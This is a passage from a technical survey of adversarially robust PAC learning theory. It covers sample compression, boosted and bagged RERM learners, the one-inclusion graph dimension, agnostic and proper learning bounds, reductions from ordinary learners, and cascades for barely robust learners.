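So far the vote is robust only on the training examples. To extend this to new examples, the proof uses sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. A compression scheme keeps a few training examples and reconstructs from them a classifier that is right on the whole sample. Uniform convergence over the robust loss class can't provide this extension, because that class may have infinite VC dimension.

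In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with classifiers that label points inside an upright rectangle 1 and points outside it 0. We keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest examples with label 1. The smallest upright rectangle around these four contains every example with label 1. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no example with label 0.

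The scheme is easy to make robust. If the adversary can shift each coordinate by up to r, the reconstruction step widens the rectangle by r on every side. The wider rectangle classifies the sample correctly under every attack, provided that some rectangle does. The same four examples still determine it.

Suppose that s examples, taken in a certain order, determine the classifier. Fix in advance which s positions in the sample they occupy. The other m − s examples had no influence on the classifier, so they serve as a fresh test set. If its robust risk is above ε, it withstands every attack on all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−s). There are at most m^s ways to choose the positions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that the scheme reconstructs with zero robust risk on the sample has a true robust risk of at most

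(s ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − s).

For the rectangle, with s = 4, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.4%. The proof involves counting subsets of the sample, not patterns of failure, so it works for the robust risk exactly as it does for the ordinary error rate.

The thinned vote has on the order of d* members, and q training examples determine each of them through RERM. In total, s is therefore on the order of d·d*. Montasser and colleagues conclude that in the realizable setting, robust learning needs at most on the order of

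(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ)

examples. The size of the perturbation sets does not appear.

The class on which every proper learner fails has d = 1, so its dual dimension is at most 3. A fixed number of examples is therefore enough to learn it robustly for each ε and δ. As in the earlier example with three inputs, a vote of any three different classifiers from the same group labels all of that group's perturbed inputs correctly.

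### The cost of the 2019 learner

For some classes of VC dimension 10, d* is 2,047, so the product d·d* is 20,470 before constants and logarithms, whereas ordinary learning depends on d alone. In general, the bound can be exponential in d, but it is much smaller for many familiar classes. Montasser notes that d* is at most polynomial in d for feedforward networks of threshold units and no larger than d for halfspaces. For halfspaces, though, RERM alone needs only on the order of d examples, up to logarithms, so the boosted vote has no advantage there.

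Montasser and colleagues suggested that better compression schemes might lower the bound. Cai and colleagues have since found a scheme for ordinary learning that keeps on the order of d² log² d examples for any class, and an AI system produced the proof autonomously. The scheme doesn't carry over directly to robust learning because, when applied to perturbed points, it would keep perturbed points that can't be identified from the training examples alone. In the 2019 proof, RERM avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation of the examples it receives. The exponential dependence was removed in 2026 through bagging rather than compression.

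The learner's computational demands far exceed its demands for data. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times, once for each subset, and a sample of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten examples. Storing and updating the boosting weights also takes time and memory on the order of m^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their rule might not be practical. They concluded more broadly that researchers should try improper methods, such as bagging and other ensembles, instead of only minimising the robust risk within one class.

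### When no classifier is perfectly robust

The boosting proof needs RERM to achieve zero robust error on each small subset, which may be impossible in the agnostic setting. Montasser and colleagues handled this setting with a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff had devised for ordinary learning in 2016.

The learner runs RERM once on the whole sample and discards the examples on which the resulting classifier fails. The remaining examples form a largest possible set on which some member of H has zero robust risk. For the six points on a line from the first section, at radius 2, the learner could discard the input 3 and keep the other five, which the threshold 3.5 classifies correctly under every attack.

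Let M₀ be the number of examples that the realizable learner needs for ε = δ = 1/3. For any weighting of the remaining examples, M₀ random draws give it at least a 2/3 chance of producing a classifier with a weighted robust risk of at most 1/3, so some choice of M₀ examples must produce one. Boosting can combine these classifiers, this time with weights on whole examples, where a voter counts as right on an example only if it classifies every perturbation of it correctly. A, B and C would be useless as voters here because none of them is robust on the example. The realizable learner's outputs can work because each is already a robust majority vote, and the final classifier is a majority vote over them.

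With α = 1/8, about 48 ln m rounds are enough for the final vote to be robust on all the remaining examples. It can fail only on the discarded ones, so its robust risk on the sample is no higher than that of the best classifier in H. At most M₀(1 + 48 ln m) examples determine the vote, so the compression argument applies again. Because the vote may now make errors on the sample, the proof has to use Hoeffding's inequality, which changes the dependence on ε from 1/ε to 1/ε². The total is on the order of

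(M₀/ε²) log²(M₀/ε) + (1/ε²) log(1/δ)

examples.

The reduction works with any realizable learner, so a better learner improves the agnostic bound through M₀. But the squared logarithm remains, so, as Hanneke and Shaeiri point out, the reduction falls short of the optimal agnostic rate even when it starts from an optimal realizable learner.

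## How many examples does robust learning need?

In the realizable setting, robust learning needs on the order of d/ε examples, the same as ordinary learning. The 2019 boosting proof left this open, because its bound grows with d·d* and the dual dimension d* can be exponential in d. Two papers in 2026 removed the factor d* by replacing boosting with bagging, which trains classifiers independently on random parts of the sample and takes their majority vote.

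### A graph of every possible dataset

For a particular adversary, the VC dimension can greatly overstate how many examples robust learning needs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give an extreme case in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. Suppose the hypothesis class contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but a robust classifier must give every input the same label, so the learner can find that label from a single example. They therefore looked for a quantity that depends on the perturbation sets as well as on the class.

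They started with leave-one-out error. The learner trains on all but one of m examples, and it fails if any attack on the removed example succeeds. This is repeated with each example removed in turn, and the failures are counted. All m examples come from the same distribution, so any of them could equally well have been the test example. The expected robust risk of a learner with m − 1 training examples is therefore the expected number of failures divided by m.

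The global one-inclusion graph turns the search for a good learner into the problem of choosing a direction for each edge of a graph. Each vertex is a dataset of m labelled examples that some member of H classifies correctly under every attack. An edge joins two datasets if they share m − 1 examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels but can be perturbed to the same input z. A learner trained on the shared examples and given z cannot determine which original z came from. Whatever label it predicts is wrong for one of the datasets, so we can record the prediction by directing the edge toward the other.

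The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one edge pointing away. Any orientation of the edges gives a learner whose expected robust risk, with m − 1 training examples, is at most the largest out-degree divided by m. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced an older graph for ordinary learning that covers only the training inputs and one test input. With that graph, two adversarial perturbations of the same input could lead to two different graphs and two different labels. The global graph avoids this by including all datasets.

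For thresholds on a line, the out-degree can be kept to at most 1. Suppose the adversary can move a point by at most r, and the learner labels a point 0 if it lies no more than r above the largest training input with label 0, and 1 otherwise. Removing an example then causes an error only if it was the largest one with label 0, so 99 training examples are enough to bring the expected robust risk down to 1%.

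For any class and perturbation sets, the orientation with the smallest possible maximum out-degree gives a nearly optimal learner. With 2m − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times what any other learner achieves with m. Montasser and colleagues used the graph to define a dimension D, the largest m for which some finite part of the graph has no good orientation, meaning that every orientation leaves some dataset with an out-degree of at least m/3. For thresholds, D is at most 3. They proved that a class is robustly learnable exactly when D is finite, and that in the realizable setting the necessary number of examples lies between the order of D/ε and the order of

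(D/ε) log²(D/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

This settled the question in terms of D, but D is hard to calculate. They could conclude from the 2019 bound only that D is at most of order d·d*, up to logarithms, but they conjectured that D is at most a constant times d, whatever the perturbation sets. Finding a learner that makes on the order of d leave-one-out errors on every robustly realizable dataset would prove the conjecture, because any learner's predictions orient the graph.

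### One perturbation against many classifiers

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026 with an algorithm that is simple to state.

1. Pick a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and run RERM on them.
3. Repeat both steps N times and take the majority vote of the N classifiers.

If some member of H has zero robust risk, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust risk is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. The number of voters, N, is of order d* + log(1/δ).

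The proof turns on exchanging a supremum and an expectation. Write f_S for the classifier that RERM returns from a random sample S. Its expected robust risk is

E over (x, y) of E over S of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For some classes, this stays above a fixed constant for suitable distributions at every sample size, because the adversary can pick a new z for each S. Montasser studied a different quantity:

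E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of Pr over S (f_S(z) ≠ y) ].

Here the adversary has to commit to one z against the whole range of classifiers that RERM might return.

The two quantities can differ greatly. Take the class from the impossibility theorem with 30 inputs, where each classifier fails on exactly 10 of them. Suppose the sample contains ten different inputs, and RERM picks at random among the 184,756 classifiers that withstand every attack on those ten. On any unseen input, half of these classifiers fail. But no two classifiers share an exceptional point, so any single perturbation fools at most one of the 184,756.

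To bound the second quantity in general, Montasser fixes a rule φ, before drawing the sample, that sends every input x to one of its perturbations. Labelling φ(x) correctly is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. RERM acts as ERM for this problem because it correctly labels every perturbation of each training example x, including φ(x). Standard theory then shows that, on average, a fraction of about d/m of RERM's possible outputs mislabel φ(x), up to a logarithmic factor.

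The same bound holds for every φ, including the one that picks, for each x, the perturbation that fools the largest share of RERM's outputs. This choice depends on the distribution of outputs but not on any particular output, so it can be fixed in advance. To avoid the logarithm, Montasser uses a recent result from ordinary learning to bound the average square of the share of outputs fooled. So the probability of drawing an example on which some single perturbation fools at least half of the outputs is of order d/m.

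A real learner has only one sample, so the algorithm resamples from it instead of drawing fresh ones. When we draw m − 1 times with replacement from m examples, we miss any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Classifiers trained on the example are right on it under every attack, so only classifiers that missed it can get it wrong. Excluding the example from every resample therefore raises the share of classifiers that are wrong on any given perturbation of it by a factor of at most e. This gives on the order of d leave-one-out errors, as the conjecture requires.

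The dual dimension d* appears only at the end of the proof. The proof first analyses a vote over all possible resamples, which nobody could compute, and then shows that on the order of d* random resamples approximate that vote at every point. The 2019 proof reduced its vote in the same way, but its compression argument had to include the training examples used for every voter, so its sample size depended on d*. With a leave-one-out argument, the number of voters doesn't affect the sample size, so d* affects only the amount of computation.

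When each U(x) has at most k members, the bagged vote also avoids the log k factor in the sample size for a single RERM call.

### At most 60d errors

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof that relies only on counting. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each of the m training examples with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on those kept. The final prediction is the majority vote over all 2^m possible subsets. Both papers disclose that AI models contributed. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from an extended exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

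They prove that binomial bagging makes at most 60d leave-one-out errors on any robustly realizable sample of any size m. Let q be the number of errors. For each error, fix a perturbation z_i of the removed example that the vote trained on the other examples gets wrong. Consider the classifiers that RERM returns from all 2^m subsets of the full sample.

1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those produce a classifier that is wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong at z_i.
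2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q fixed points. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. Members of H can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q ≥ d. Some single pattern of errors, with at least q/5 errors in it, must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
4. A classifier that is wrong at z_i cannot have trained on example i, because RERM would have made it right on every perturbation of that example. All the subsets behind this pattern thus omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.

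Comparing the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q. The inequality fails once q reaches 60d, so there must be fewer than 60d errors.

As in Montasser's proof, the crucial step is to fix one perturbation per example before considering the classifiers. After that, only the labels at q points matter, and the VC dimension of H limits how many labelings are possible. The argument therefore doesn't use the robust loss class, whose VC dimension may be infinite.

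With d = 3 and 18,000 training examples, the expected robust risk is at most 180/18,001, just under 1%. This holds for every class of VC dimension 3, every choice of perturbation sets and every robustly realizable distribution. The constant 60 is larger than necessary. For d = 3 the inequality already fails at q = 122, so about 12,100 examples would be enough for the same 1% bound.

The bound also settles the 2022 conjecture with an explicit constant. If we orient each edge of the global graph according to the predictions of binomial bagging, every dataset has out-degree at most 60d, so D is at most 180d.

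An expected risk of 1% is weaker than a PAC guarantee. By Markov's inequality, it allows a 5% chance that the actual risk exceeds 20%. To get a stronger guarantee, the learner runs binomial bagging on the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1 and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The classifier trained on the first t examples has not seen example t + 1, so that example is a fair test of it. It fails this test with probability at most 60d/(t + 1), and these probabilities add up to at most about 83d, however large m is.

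A concentration inequality for sequences of tests then shows that the average robust risk of these classifiers is very unlikely to be much higher than expected. The final vote, like any majority vote, has at most twice the average robust risk of its members. This gives a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

### The agnostic rate

A plain majority vote is not enough when no member of H is perfectly robust, because its robust risk can be twice the average robust risk of the predictors that vote. Doubling does no harm when that average is close to zero. But if the best member of H has a robust risk of 0.20, agnostic learning requires a risk of at most 0.20 + ε, so a bound of 0.40 is too weak to be useful.

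Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep each input's score, the fraction of RERM classifiers that label it 1, and learn the cut-off from held-out examples. Let p be the highest score the adversary can reach if the example has label 0, or 1 minus the lowest score it can reach if the label is 1. A cut-off drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 fails on the example with probability p, so some cut-off has a robust risk no higher than the average of p.

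They bound that average by comparing the examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. Suppose the best classifier in H makes r robust errors on the whole sample. On average, half of these fall in the subset. RERM does at least as well on the subset as that classifier, so on average it makes at most r/2 robust errors there. On the omitted examples, the expected number of errors at the worst perturbations is half the sum of the values of p from the leave-one-out score.

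If RERM were wrong much more often on omitted examples than on kept ones, its errors would match the coin flips that decided which examples to omit. For fixed perturbations of m examples, a bound on Rademacher complexity limits this gap to order √(dm). The sum of the p values is therefore at most r plus a term of that order.

A refinement of the argument gives the final theorem. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's robust risk is at most

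R* + C [ √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ]

for some constant C. In the worst case this means on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, as in ordinary learning. If R* is small, far fewer are enough. Suppose d + log(1/δ) is 6 and m is 60,000. Leaving out C, the excess over R* is about 0.005 when R* = 0.25 and about 0.001 when R* = 0.01.

Montasser also obtained an agnostic bound by applying the 2019 reduction to the bagging algorithm. This bound is slightly weaker because the reduction adds a factor of log² m.

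### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

The 2019 learner called RERM on the order of m^d times. Bagging cuts this to the order of d*. Its calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before. Montasser's version also makes fewer calls than the sampled version of binomial bagging, which needs on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls for each of about 3m/4 starting segments of the sample.

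Montasser proved that learners with access to the class only through RERM cannot do better in general. For every d and every sample size, any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM can fail on some class with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. For that class and some robustly realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal.

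For example, when d = 1, we have d* = 3, so the learner makes only two calls. The class is built so that at most one classifier disagrees with the rest at any point. There is a point P that every classifier labels 1 except the one returned by the first call, and a point Q that every classifier labels 0 except the one returned by the second call.

| Classifier | Label at P | Label at Q |
|---|---|---|
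| First returned | 0 | 0 |
| Second returned | 1 | 1 |
| Any other | 1 | 0 |

The correct labels are 1 for P and 0 for Q, but each of the two returned classifiers gives both points the same label, so no vote or other combination of these classifiers can distinguish P from Q. A third call would return a classifier that does, and a vote of all three would label both points correctly.

For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can disagree with the rest at a point. If a learner has d* − 1 classifiers, they can split into two halves of 2^d − 1 each, with one half disagreeing at P and the other at Q. This again makes the two points look identical, but no such split is possible with d* classifiers.

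The rest of the construction removes other sources of information. The class is so large that many classifiers withstand every attack on the sample, and RERM is unlikely to return the truly robust one. The inputs are divided into many blocks, and the points in each block are shuffled independently, so examples from one block do not show which point is P in another. Montasser shows that so few answers from RERM cannot reveal much about most blocks, even if the way it breaks ties depends on the shuffling. The learner is therefore wrong almost half the time on a new block.

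More data doesn't help, because the construction uses more classifiers and blocks as the sample size grows. The theorem does not cover learners that can inspect the class directly. For d = 10, the hardest classes require 2,047 calls. For halfspaces, where d* is at most d, on the order of d calls are enough when δ is constant.

### What "no additional statistical cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarise their result as showing that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This means that, for a given d, the number of examples that suffices for every distribution and every choice of perturbation sets is the same, up to a constant factor, as the number ordinary learning needs in the worst case. It cannot be lower, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can't change anything.

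The theorem is distribution-free, meaning that it compares only the hardest distribution for each task. It is therefore consistent with robust learning being much harder than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. On many distributions, ordinary learning is much easier than its worst case, and an adversary can remove that advantage. In a well-known model with Gaussian data, for example, a robust classifier needs many more examples than an accurate one.

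Even with the same number of examples, the ordinary learner approaches the lowest ordinary risk in H, while the robust learner approaches the lowest robust risk, which may be much higher. For the six points on a line, the lowest ordinary risk was 0 and the lowest robust risk at radius 2 was 1/6.

The constants can matter in practice. The graph-based learner for thresholds reaches an expected robust risk of 1% with 99 examples, while the general bound requires about 6,000. For large networks, the size of d is itself the obstacle. For a network with a VC dimension of ten million, the bound allows about 600 million leave-one-out errors, so guaranteeing a risk of 1% would take about 60 billion examples.

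The guarantee is for an improper learner, which may output a predictor outside H. A learner that must choose its predictor from H can need far more examples to achieve robustness than the guarantee suggests.

### When a single member of the class is enough

For some classes, a learner can replace the vote with a single member of the class. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the projection number k_p to measure this. It is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H (repeats allowed), some member of H agrees with the majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of the collection disagree with that vote.

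Thresholds have projection number k_p = 2, because the middle threshold in any collection agrees with the majority vote wherever there is no tie. The class with three inputs and three classifiers from the impossibility proof has k_p = 3, because the majority vote of all three labels every point 1, only one of the three disagrees at any exceptional point, and no classifier in the class labels every point 1. By the same reasoning, the version with 30 inputs has k_p equal to its number of classifiers, about 30 million. The full class, on which every proper learner fails, has infinite k_p.

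Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging and then return a member of H that agrees with the vote in this sense. Suppose that classifier fails on a removed example, at the perturbation z_i. Then at least 1/k_p of the RERM classifiers trained without the example must be wrong at z_i. If fewer were wrong, the majority would be right there by a wide enough margin that the chosen member of H would have to agree with it. The counting proof works as before, with 1/k_p in place of 1/2, and limits the errors to the order of k_p·d·log k_p. A proper learner therefore needs at most on the order of

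(k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting.

This bound improves on the earlier one even without an adversary. Bousquet and colleagues gave a bound of order k_p²(d log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε for ordinary proper learning, so for k_p = 10 the main term falls by a factor of ten. Their lower bound grows only with log k_p, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. An infinite projection number does not rule out proper learning for every adversary, since RERM alone may work if the perturbation sets are small enough.

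### The sample size for a particular adversary

The 2026 theorems give the best bound that depends only on d. For a fixed class and fixed perturbation sets, the number of examples needed can be much smaller, and bagging may need many more than that.

Montasser and colleagues constructed a case in which the gap is infinite. For every whole number i there is an input a_i with label 1, an input b_i with label 0, and a point c_i between them. Every classifier in H labels every a_i and b_i correctly, but H contains a classifier for each possible labeling of the points c_i, so its VC dimension is infinite. For each i, the adversary can move either a_i or b_i to c_i, but never both.

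A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can label each c_i correctly without seeing any examples. A learner that knows only the perturbation sets of its training examples, which the 2022 paper calls a local learner, has to guess for every pair it hasn't seen. On a distribution spread evenly over 3m pairs, its expected robust risk after m examples is at least 1/6 for some choice of perturbation sets. Adversarial training and bagged RERM are local learners. Randomized smoothing is not a local learner, because it uses the perturbation set when it makes a prediction.

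The graph-based learner does use this information, and the dimension D gives the required sample size for each pair of hypothesis class and perturbation sets, up to a factor of log²(D/ε). *Robust Online Learning* (2026) still cites this dimension as the characterisation of robust PAC learnability. But proving a lower bound on D requires ruling out every orientation of some part of the graph, which is rarely practical.

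Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler candidate that does not use orientations. Their full-degree dimension is the largest m for which the graph has a finite subgraph where every dataset has at least one edge for each of its m examples. When the adversary can't change anything, this dimension equals the VC dimension. They conjectured that it determines the number of examples needed for every class and adversary, up to factors that depend on ε and δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this conjecture as open.

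## Can boosting turn an ordinary or weakly robust learner into a robust one?

In theory, boosting can make an ordinary or weakly robust learner robust if the learner keeps succeeding on the difficult data that boosting gives it. The boosted vote of 2019 and the bagged votes of 2026 both start from RERM, which returns a classifier that withstands every attack on its training examples whenever H contains one. Many training programs instead produce accurate classifiers with no robustness, or classifiers that are robust on only a small part of the data.

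### Starting from an ordinary learner

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) showed how to build a robust learner from any ordinary PAC learner for H. The booster chooses the data, and the ordinary learner returns a classifier. The method doesn't depend on how the learner works, but it does require the perturbation set of each training example to be known and finite.

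The obvious method is to list every perturbation of every training example and boost on that list, as in the 2019 proof. The difference is that in each round the ordinary learner trains on points drawn from the list. For a list of N points, about 112 ln N rounds produce a majority vote with zero robust risk on the training sample.

This doesn't show how well the vote will do on new examples. The 2019 compression proof works only if each voter can be rebuilt from a few of the original training examples, but these voters are built from perturbed points. Montasser and colleagues therefore run the obvious method inside a second boosting loop.

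1. Put weights on all perturbations of the full sample, and draw a fixed number of them.
2. Replace each drawn point with the training example it came from.
3. Run the obvious method on all perturbations of those few examples, and thin the resulting vote to on the order of d* members.
4. Treat this small vote as a single voter, update the weights on the full list, and repeat.
5. Return the majority vote of a random selection of these voters.

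Step 3 produces a classifier that withstands every attack on the chosen examples, which is what RERM would have supplied. The method needs on the order of d·d*²/ε training examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of perturbations. Here d and d* describe the classifiers that the ordinary learner can return, which may lie outside H.

If |U| is the largest number of perturbations that any input has, the number of calls to the ordinary learner is on the order of

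(log m + log|U|)² + log(1/δ).

The number of calls in the earlier method of Attias and colleagues grew with |U| log²|U|. Even log²|U| alone can be large. For the CIFAR-10 perturbations counted earlier, the natural logarithm of |U| is about 8,700. With the constant 112, each loop takes nearly a million rounds, so the whole algorithm makes about a trillion calls. No computer could store the list of perturbations either. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a procedure that draws perturbations with the right probabilities, but such a procedure may be hard to build.

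The ordinary learner must also succeed on every distribution that some member of H labels correctly, as PAC learning requires, including the mixtures of attacked inputs on which boosting concentrates. A learner that is accurate only on natural photographs is therefore not enough, and nor is a single trained classifier, because the booster has to retrain on new data.

Some dependence on |U| is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues constructed an adversary for which any reduction must call the ordinary learner at least log|U|/log(2/ε) times, unless the training sample is enormous. Here ε is the error that the ordinary learner guarantees. In the proof, this learner has a sequence of classifiers. With ε = 0.1, each corrects 95% of the mistakes left by the one before. Given any data, the learner returns the first classifier whose error on those data is at most 10%.

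The booster has no information about where the remaining mistakes are, so it cannot reliably choose data that make the learner skip to a later classifier. If each input has 8,000 perturbations, the first three classifiers mislabel 400, 20 and 1 of them. After three calls to the learner, the booster can only guess the correct label of the last perturbation.

The upper bound contains the square of log|U|, while the lower bound contains only log|U|. Bagging should narrow this gap. Montasser notes that bagging can improve reductions of this kind because they all use their starting learner to imitate RERM. Here, bagging could replace the outer loop, and the number of calls would then grow with log|U| instead of its square.

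### When the learner can only query an attack

Some of the most important perturbation sets, such as all changes to a photograph that a person would not notice, cannot be written down. Adversarial training needs only a program that attacks the current classifier, not the whole set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can guarantee when it has access to such an attack. In the paper's main model, the learner submits a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack, which either returns a perturbation that the classifier mislabels or confirms that none exists.

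With access only to a perfect attack, an ordinary learner can need as many as |U| queries, even if it is ERM with classifiers of VC dimension 1. Each query reveals one perturbation, and ERM may return a classifier that corrects the error on that perturbation and on as few others as possible. An online learner avoids this problem because it updates its classifier after every mistake and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples that some classifier in H labels correctly.

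Suppose H contains every rule that outputs 1 if at least one bit on some list is 1. The online learner starts with all n bits on its list. Whenever it wrongly outputs 1, it removes every bit that was 1 in that input. It removes at least one bit after each mistake and never removes a bit on the true list, so M = n.

CycleRobust goes through the training examples in turn, attacks the current classifier on each, and gives every successful perturbation to the online learner. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Each successful attack counts as a mistake by the online learner, so if the learner makes at most M mistakes, at most M attacks succeed, however large the perturbation sets are. The smallest M that any online learner can guarantee for H is the Littlestone dimension, L. With the best online learner, CycleRobust needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples and about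 L times as many queries.

L can be much larger than the VC dimension d. For thresholds that can take any of 2³² positions on a line, d = 1 but L = 32, because an adversary can force the learner to search by repeated halving. For thresholds on the whole line, L is infinite. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner with a perfect attack can robustly learn H exactly when L is finite. For the 2³² thresholds, a learner may need about 16 queries to the attack even if it already knows the distribution D, so more examples cannot replace queries.

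The number of examples, by contrast, need not depend on L. Montasser and colleagues combined CycleRobust with the 2019 boosted vote and reduced the sample size to order d·d*²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. However, their learner ran CycleRobust on every small subset of a sample, so the number of queries was exponential in d and d*. Bagging runs CycleRobust on only about d* random resamples, and Montasser concludes that this reduces the number of queries to L times a polynomial in d and d*.

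These results assume that the attack finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. The standard attack on networks, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss, and it can fail to find one. With an imperfect attack, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only that the same attack will rarely succeed on new examples, so a better attack may still succeed often.

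If the operators of a deployed system can detect successful attacks and find out the true labels, the system can keep learning. If some member of H is also perfectly robust, at most L attacks on an online learner will ever succeed, whatever methods the attackers use.

### Starting from a learner that is robust on a tenth of the data

Suppose a learner is accurate but robust on only a fraction β of the data. If β is above 1/2 under every weighting of the examples, ordinary boosting turns it into a robust learner. Below 1/2, a majority vote can fail on every example. For instance, if each of ten classifiers is robust on a different tenth of the data, an attack on any example may fool the nine classifiers that aren't robust on it.

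*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) replaces the vote with a cascade, in which each classifier is used only where it is robust. On every robustly realizable distribution, the starting learner must produce a classifier that has small ordinary error and, for at least a fraction β of inputs x, gives x the same label as every other input that shares a perturbation with x. If the adversary can move inputs by up to r, two inputs share a perturbation when they are within 2r of each other, so the learner must be robust at twice the radius, but only on a fraction β of the data.

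The larger radius lets the cascade determine which classifier to trust. Given a possibly altered input z, the cascade checks whether a classifier h assigns the same label to every original that the adversary could have turned into z. If it does, the cascade uses that label. Otherwise h abstains. The true original x is always among these candidates, so any label h gives is h(x). An attack can make h abstain, but it can cause a wrong label only if h was already wrong about x. If h is constant within 2r of x, an attack cannot make it abstain.

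The algorithm, β-RoBoost, works as follows.

1. Train the first classifier on a sample from D.
2. Draw new examples, and discard those on which an earlier classifier is robust at radius 2r.
3. Train the next classifier on the examples that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds in total, or stop early if fewer and fewer examples remain.
5. To label a new input, go through the classifiers in order and use the first one that does not abstain.

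Each round covers at least a fraction β of the data that the earlier rounds missed, so at most (1 − β)^T remains at the end. If each classifier has an ordinary error of at most ε′ on its own training distribution, wrong answers add at most ε′/β. The total robust risk is therefore at most

ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 10% and a target robust risk of ε = 10%, the algorithm takes 30 rounds. The share of the data on which no classifier is robust falls from 90% after one round to 35% after ten, 12% after twenty and 4% after thirty. The theorem sets ε′ = βε/2, or 0.5%, which adds at most 5 percentage points to the robust risk, for a total of about 9%.

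However, the learner must reach an ordinary error of 0.5% in every round, even on examples where all the earlier classifiers failed. The cascade also needs about 1,200 times as many examples as a single run of the learner, because later rounds discard most of the examples they draw.

Blum and colleagues relax the accuracy requirement by applying ordinary boosting to the cascades that β-RoBoost produces. About 18 rounds of β-RoBoost bring the robust risk down to 1/3, and boosting then combines on the order of log m such cascades. For β = 10%, an ordinary error of β/6, or 1.7%, is enough to reach any target robust risk. They left open whether the permitted error must shrink with β. In another variant, only the first classifier needs labelled data, because it labels the examples for later rounds. This variant requires a learner that can tolerate a few wrong labels.

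### Why twice the radius is necessary

Boosting requires robustness at 2r to obtain it at r. Blum and colleagues proved that any learner that achieves robustness at r can be converted, by moving its decision boundary, into one that is robust at 2r on nearly half of the data.

Let h be a classifier with robust risk ε < 1/4 at radius r. An input is robustly 0 if h labels it 0 and no attack of radius r changes that label. A new classifier labels everything within 2r of these inputs as 0 and everything else as 1. It is robust at radius 2r on every input that was robustly 0 under h.

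The change does not affect any input that was robustly 1, because such an input cannot lie within 2r of one that was robustly 0. If it did, the two would share a perturbation, and h would have to give that perturbation both labels. The new classifier can therefore make new mistakes only where h was not robust, and its ordinary error is at most 2ε. Doing this for the more common label gives β ≥ (1 − ε)/2.

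In the first section's example, six points lie on a line, with label 0 at 0, 1 and 3 and label 1 at 6, 8 and 9. The threshold 4.5 classifies all six correctly under any attack of radius 1. The conversion moves the threshold to 5.5, which makes the points 0, 1 and 3 robust at radius 2 and still labels the other three correctly, so β = 1/2. The cascade doesn't need a single threshold that is robust on all six points at radius 2, and none exists.

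Robustness at the original radius is not enough when β is 1/2 or less. Blum and colleagues use pairs like those in the previous section. Every classifier in H labels a_i as 1 and b_i as 0, but the points c_i can have any labels. Here, the adversary can move both a_i and b_i to c_i, so each robustly realizable distribution includes only one input from each pair.

A learner that ignores its data and labels each c_i by a coin flip has no ordinary error and is robust on half of the data on average. Yet no learner can guarantee a robust risk below 1/2, since examples from some pairs carry no information about the others. The condition at twice the radius excludes the coin-flipping learner, because its classifier gives a_i and b_i different labels even though they share a perturbation.

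In practice, β-RoBoost depends on certification. In each round, it must determine on which examples the latest classifier is robust at radius 2r, and to label an input, it must check a whole ball of possible original inputs. For linear classifiers, certification requires only a distance calculation.

Montasser tested the algorithm in 2023 with linear classifiers that distinguished odd from even handwritten digits, under attacks bounded in Euclidean distance. Two rounds raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 80.05% at radius 0.5, and from 48.1% to 70.12% at radius 1. For deep networks, Blum and colleagues proposed adversarial training at twice the target radius, followed by further rounds on the examples where the network is not robust. They did not establish whether adversarial training would keep making progress on those examples, and left that to experiment.

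### Boosted networks in 2021 and 2022

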